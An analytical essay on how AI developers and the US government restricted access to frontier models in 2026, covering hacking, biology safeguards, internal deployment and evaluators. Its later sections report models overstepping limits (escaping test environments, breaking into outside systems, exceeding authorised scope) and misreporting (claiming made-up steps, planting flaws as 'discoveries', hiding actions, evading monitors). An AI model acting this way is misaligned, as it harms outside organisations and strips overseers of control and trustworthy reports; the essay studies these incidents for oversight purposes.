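A few attacks show signs of AI use. In the OpenSSH case, a group installed a backdoor that appears to have been written with AI, according to the security company GreyNoise. In October, attackers combined the PHP flaw with another in Linux and took full control of 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which reported the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.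 Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaw four days before its disclosure, so somebody already knew about it, but it is unclear how.

None of these accounts identifies the model that the attackers used, or shows that it was as capable as Mythos Preview. That is weak grounds for thinking it never happened. An exploit doesn't carry a label with the name of its author, and a developer can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines. If investigators could identify the model behind one attack in ten, ten attacks with a Mythos-level model would leave no identified case about a third of the time:

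0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Attacks that use zero-days are harder still to count, since the victims may not know that anything has happened.

Low numbers also don't show that restricting Mythos Preview worked. Attackers may have had no access to such a model, or they may have had one and found stolen passwords easier to use. Garrity notes that almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing are being exploited, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic oversold the project. A successful head start would have the same result, because defenders would have fixed those flaws first. Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, so nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

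### Would wider access have protected more people?

Critics of the small launch group argue that it left out most of the people who needed help. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best hacking tools. It had about 50 partners at the time and was adding 150. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomed the expansion but said it was a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

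The timing strengthens the critics' case. After GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview in May, each extra month of a closed list hurt the defenders it excluded, while the capability was spreading anyway. OpenAI was already giving more people access through its tiers.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, while volunteers took seven months to patch 629 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for an outside maintainer. The comparison is rough because the severity of the 2,100 flaws isn't public. Still, it suggests that more flaws get fixed when more people who own code and are paid to repair it have the tools.

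But those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, and didn't need Mythos Preview. That weakens the case for wider access to the restricted model, at least for finding and fixing ordinary flaws. A small software company left off Anthropic's list in April could still have done a lot with the models it could buy.

Supporters of limiting access to the small group also reply that a clinic or a town's water company mostly runs software that other people wrote. A clinic can't repair a flaw in Windows, however good its AI model is. It becomes safer when Microsoft fixes the flaw and the clinic installs the update, so giving Microsoft early access protects the clinic better than giving the clinic early access would. They add that each additional account gives attackers another way to reach the model, and that more people searching the same open-source code would have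 sent more reports to maintainers who were already asking for fewer.

This reply is convincing for organisations that only use software. It is much less convincing for those that write software, such as small vendors and the maintainers of open-source projects outside the first group. They can repair what they find, and Anthropic could have admitted more of them sooner with strict limits on which code they could examine. But the gain would have been modest without more people to do the repairs. Most of Anthropic's launch funding went to credits for using the model. Given the November results, spending a larger share on paid repair work would probably have protected more small organisations than adding more partners.

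## Does the same reasoning hold for biology?

Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions over biology in 2025, well before they did so over hacking, but those precautions hardly changed who could use the models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

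Both models were generally available. The companies blocked a narrow range of requests and allowed most biology questions. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, saying the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic also removed users who kept trying to jailbreak the model, paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a universal jailbreak, and then fixed the vulnerability.

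Thirteen months after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic made the change mainly because it had become worried about experts as well as novices.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for each group. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

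In April 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this already covered many models, because they made threat actors more productive in general. It said it had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert. The current wording, from June, is stricter about the help a model gives, which must "functionally substitute" for the missing expertise, but the weapon no longer has to be worse than COVID-19.

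The new wording explains how Anthropic could report in June that Claude Mythos 5 would probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of developing a novel weapon, yet conclude that the model had not crossed CB-2. Suppose one team already employs every specialist it needs, and the model raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%. Another team lacks those specialists, and its chance stays close to zero even with the model. The model remains below the threshold because it doesn't replace the expertise the second team lacks, even though it doubles the danger from the first.

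CB-2 is therefore a poor guide to the added danger from people who can already nearly make such weapons. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. The teams designed ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

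Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are very few. If every ranking of the teams were equally likely, generalists would take the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

Specialists could have a real advantage and still lose a contest this small.

The evidence against Mythos 5 meeting the CB-2 threshold came largely from experts who tried to use it for weapons development. They found that it combined published work well but rarely produced anything new. It tended to accept the user's plan, and sometimes went ahead despite noticing a flaw. Five teams planned a catastrophic attack in a trial, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

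In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger exercises with people and carry out independent risk assessments. More outside testing would help, but it can't make the evidence as good as it is for hacking, because nobody can responsibly build a novel weapon to check a model's design.

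### Why the filter became so broad

Anthropic said it was no longer relying on its narrow filter because it was concerned that well-resourced malicious groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Anthropic's example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genetic material into the body. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this, but Mythos-class models did better than AI systems built for work on proteins. Anthropic considered this promising for gene therapy but also risky, because the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so success doesn't show that a model can design a whole virus.

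It is hard to block such help without also blocking medicine. Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can disguise their work as such research. Anthropic also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

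Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, which took over the diverted biology requests, as having CB-1 capabilities. The narrow filter against known weapons therefore still has to work on Opus 5, while the broad filter on Fable 5 is meant to deny experts the additional help.

Neither filter protects against theft of the weights. Anthropic wrote that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. So the broad filter, which Anthropic introduced partly because of well-resourced attackers, may not stop the best-resourced ones. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

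There is little public evidence of real attempts to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September, Anthropic said it had found examples in which its systems could have been used towards developing them. The claim "met some skepticism", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

### How much did AI help novices in a laboratory?

CB-1 depends on whether a model can help a novice do laboratory work, which is hard to judge from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus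 that doesn't cause disease.

All participants could search the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

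Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made things worse, and so few people finished that it isn't good evidence that the models were useless either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

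Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could range from a modest handicap to more than a doubling, though a benefit is more likely than not. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

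The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving, people are learning to use them better, and future tools may automate some laboratory work. But the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials.

The trial provides almost no evidence about CB-2. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and in Anthropic's chemistry exercises, participants with more expertise got more from Mythos 5. In one exercise, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift for those with the model. This evidence is newer and comes from a much stronger model, but the chemists produced plans on paper, and the laboratory trial shows how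 difficult the lab work that follows can be.

### Vaccines take longer than patches

Anthropic's argument for giving defenders a head start in hacking depends on defenders being able to fix many flaws before attackers find them. The argument mostly fails on this point in biology. A software maker can remove the exact flaw an attacker would have used and release the fix within days, but people preparing for a new disease usually can't finish a vaccine until they know what the disease is.

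Defenders had a head start of five to six months over open-weight hacking models. In biology, that would have been too short to develop and authorise a vaccine, even for people who knew which virus to expect. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, but authorisation still came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and much of the world waited longer for doses.

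Biological harm is also harder to reverse. A company can often restore its computers from backups, but a disease may keep spreading after the police have caught whoever released it. Anthropic's approach to hacking, which relies on catching jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale, is therefore riskier for biology, because one missed jailbreak could be enough to cause an outbreak. The slow pace of laboratory work helps somewhat, because it may give investigators weeks or months to notice an attempt before anyone is hurt.

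The idea that the same ability helps attackers and defenders is also only loosely true in biology. When a defender uses Mythos 5 to find and repair a software flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw. A company that designs a cancer drug with the same model may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't make anyone safer from an engineered virus. Early access for biologists in general is justified by the medicine they produce. Only those who work on defenses such as vaccines, disease detection or the screening of DNA orders get a head start over attackers.

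The rest of the argument applies better to biology. The case for waiting until safeguards are good enough is stronger than it is for hacking, because each failure could do more harm. A restriction can still provide time to prepare, even though other developers will probably reach similar abilities. But that time is much less useful if nobody spends it improving detection, stockpiling protective equipment or building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Most of that work doesn't require a frontier model.

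Vetting should be more practical in biology, at least for work on dangerous pathogens. Almost every organisation that writes software has a reason to look for flaws in it, but far fewer people need help changing how a virus behaves, so an AI developer could review each laboratory, and perhaps each project, by hand.

An invented example shows why a developer might have to screen users before helping them with biology. Suppose that helping an attacker does 10,000 times as much harm as helping an honest laboratory does good. The developer should then help only if the chance that an applicant is an attacker is below about 1 in 10,000. If 1 applicant in 5,000 is an attacker, it should refuse them all. If it first runs checks that stop 80% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants, the chance that an applicant who passes is an attacker falls to about 1 in 22,500, and the developer can help those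 who pass. If the harm is 100,000 times the benefit, these checks aren't good enough, and the developer needs either stricter ones or a limit on what even approved users can do.

Restrictions on biology should therefore probably cover fewer subjects than Fable 5's original filter but last longer than Anthropic's restrictions on hacking may need to. Health questions, teaching and most clinical work should be open to everyone. Pathogen research should require approval, with priority for people who work on defences. Drug design is the hardest case, because it has many legitimate users and some of it depends on the same skills as weapons research.

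### Access for biologists

In June, Anthropic planned an access programme for biologists. By 27 August, it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By mid-November, life scientists could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Life Sciences Verification Program also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that allow more biology than those on the public versions.

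Anthropic has also exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure.

Researchers outside these arrangements still lose a lot. At the launch of Fable 5, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers over the diverted requests. In August, after narrowing the filter, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could still use only Opus-class models.

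How much they lose depends on the task. Anthropic published these scores for designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 85.1% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 79.1% |

The ordinary Opus model, with its safeguards off, did better than September's restricted Mythos model. A protein designer whose requests Opus doesn't block may therefore lose little by using it instead of Mythos. But if the two kinds of model are equally close in capability in more dangerous areas, diverting a request to Opus does little for safety, which then depends mostly on Opus's own filters.

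Confidentiality is another problem for drug companies, whose requests may contain unpublished research. Until Anthropic's customer-controlled storage system is ready, the data-retention exemption the company describes for Mythos 5.2 is for customers in its cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic's own scientists can use its best models for this work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from Mythos and Opus models while the company was blocking life-science research in its most capable public model. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and set up a biology laboratory near San Francisco. The company says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery and that it wants to work on diseases the industry neglects. The safety argument for restricting access doesn't depend on Anthropic's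 motives, but some applicants for access may now be its competitors. Anthropic should at least publish how many applicants it turns away and why.

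## Does the access decision begin before release?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff and automated agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) use a new model before the public can. The first decision about access is therefore whether to connect the model to the company's own tools and networks. Withholding the model from the public makes misuse by outsiders much less likely, but does little to limit what the model might do inside the company.

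OpenAI plans for two routes to severe harm: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model itself. Vetting and filters deal with malicious users, most of whom are outside the company. Unauthorised action requires only a model with enough skill and access, so it can happen during development as well as after release.

Claude Mythos Preview had extensive access before its release. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used it for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic. These included doing deliberately poor work on safety research, hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. The assessment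 covered only risks from use inside Anthropic because so few outsiders had the model.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let staff have a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, during which it kept the model out of its internal coding agents and let only a small group use it. Staff ran about a dozen checks at once. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, looked for signs that the model was hiding abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders considered the results before opening the model to staff on 24 February 2026.

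The reviewers found no sign of hidden goals, and the model refused to help steal its weights. But they noticed that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. It was better than its predecessor at carrying out secret side tasks without alerting a monitor.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with early versions of the model. These versions took reckless shortcuts, forced their way past technical obstacles and at times tried to hide what they had done. When staff asked them to find software flaws, they occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as discoveries, though only in a sealed environment. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. It admitted that it gave these versions to staff without knowing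 how risky they were.

A day is too short to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions. Testers who examine 10,000 sessions have less than a 10% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

In 10 million sessions of ordinary work, it would happen about 100 times.

Anthropic also found that its automated tester couldn't imitate very long sessions well, and that a small group of people couldn't produce the variety of work the whole staff did. A longer review of the same kind would have solved only part of this. Anthropic plans to run more tests inside the tools its staff use, which seems more promising. The 24-hour review was a useful check for blatant problems, but the company learned about the most serious ones by monitoring the model at work.

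### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a hacking test so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release and has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. By 18 August, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model, and was tightening limits on internet access. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also required monitoring whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

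Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be one of the riskiest things a developer does with it, because the model may have fewer safeguards than it will after release. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations.

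OpenAI stopped several kinds of work between July and September:

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The July incident and early evidence about Astra | After two weeks |
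| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | As each project met the requirements |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI wanted a safer training environment | 28 August |
| Training, tests and tool use with the most capable models | An agent got online during training on 20 September | After further precautions |

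Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August announcement as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI halted some Astra work on 7 August. Eleven days later, many projects were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

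An agent tested these rules on 20 September, when it got round a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If the alert was one of the most serious, as seems likely because the model should have been offline, staff missed the August standard by a wide margin.

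By September, OpenAI also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, much as Anthropic had done in February. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour.

### Withholding a model because of its behaviour

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

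Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might do with it. OpenAI worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra itself might do, regardless of what its users intended. Vetting users can't prevent that, and filters for dangerous subjects wouldn't help much either, because the task itself could be harmless.

The problem came with an improvement in persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. This is useful when the model runs into a bug, but dangerous when it lacks the user's permission to continue. Jain said it was still difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

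It is hard to tell from one test whether a model will stay within its limits. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI released in September, never did. But Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to attack the software supply chain without authorisation. A developer needs tests in many different settings before it can say that a model stays within its limits.

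Unlike hacking skill, a tendency to exceed instructions has no legitimate use, so a developer can try to train it away without removing anything useful to users. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to several groups of ChatGPT subscribers and through its API, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to keep working on the underlying model. Jain said the company's standard is particularly high for models it releases to users. That standard protects customers, but a model that goes beyond its instructions can also do harm inside OpenAI, where agents may be able to reach more sensitive systems.

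### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview more than three months before the public could buy Fable 5. Such a gap lets developers find problems while relatively few people use the model, correct its training before release, and use it to build better safeguards.

But outsiders fall further behind during the same delay if progress speeds up. Suppose the usefulness of the best model doubles at a steady rate. The table shows how useful the outsiders' model is compared with the insiders':

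| Delay before outsiders get the model | Usefulness doubles every four months | Usefulness doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 77% | 35% |
| 3 months | 59% | 13% |

The developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's staff could presumably use that ability before the public release.

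Outsiders may not know how large the gap is. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the US government when it slowed work on Astra in August (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A developer that said nothing could keep a large advantage that few outsiders knew about.

Developers have a strong reason to release their models because they need the revenue, but they could sell smaller models and keep the most capable one for themselves. OpenAI, for example, sold GPT-6.1 Sol but kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company. OpenAI did this for safety, but a company could make the same choice to get ahead of its rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive it had.

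Some safety researchers outside the companies want to use the best unreleased models in their own work, so that research on controlling AI doesn't fall behind research on making it more capable. The vetted programmes for cybersecurity and biology weren't designed for them. Other outsiders want to study the models themselves and need different things, such as training records, earlier versions and versions with fewer safeguards. The European code of practice asks developers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

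### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators can study how a company trains and uses a model, as well as test the finished product.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer.

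In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees an office, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the company has removed too much. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

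OpenAI had already tried a more restricted arrangement. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort and found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI had removed.

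On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
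- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of the terms have improved since the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

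Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors, according to a CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

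Companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Anthropic therefore generally withholds the details of its models' architecture, even from METR. That is a reasonable limit, but the added risk from a few evaluators should be small. In a company with 3,000 employees, six evaluators would increase the number of people with inside access by 0.2%.

A more serious limit on OpenAI's agreements, as thezvi also points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether its pauses covered everything they should have.

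## Who should decide who gets access?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their most capable models. That month the US government set up a voluntary review of such models, forced two of them offline and influenced who got access to the next one first. In mid-October, the government's rules for the review were still secret.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in May to let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, try theirs before public release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. These agreements were voluntary and did not cover which customers got access. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law.

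### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires security agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

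Under the order, a developer that chooses to take part can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the government's 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, and nothing limits how long they can have it before everyone else. If the government takes its full 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for six weeks, the public waits 72 days. Some reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

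The order cites the president's general authority but no particular statute, and says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a site that covers national security law, argues that Trump could not have lawfully created such a requirement by order alone, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order creates a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

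There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A public test could show foreign hackers what US intelligence considers possible, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling anyone, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns. A developer can't tell from the order whether its next model will be covered, so it has to ask.

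The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also warns that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government that collects sensitive details about the best models gives attackers a new target.

### The directive of 12 June

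Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

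The letter didn't stop Americans from using the models, but Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Nationality would be hard to enforce as a condition of access even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use a sales tool that sends requests to Fable 5 without the employee or Anthropic knowing. The law firm says this was the first known time the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

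The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

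Anthropic wanted government officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Evidence made public since then supports Anthropic on the technical question. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

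Officials couldn't have known all this on the first evening. It is reasonable to pause access for a few days to investigate when a government hears that someone has bypassed the safeguards of a model with strong hacking abilities, but Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. A ban on foreigners also didn't match the risk, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

#### Was the directive lawful?

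Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let it tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

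Mayer Brown finds several parts of this use new and open to challenge. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software on a remote server is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

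Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

### Approved customers and the return of Fable 5

On 26 June, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. This let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was still offline, even though it had more safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

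On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group. No known legal order required this. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

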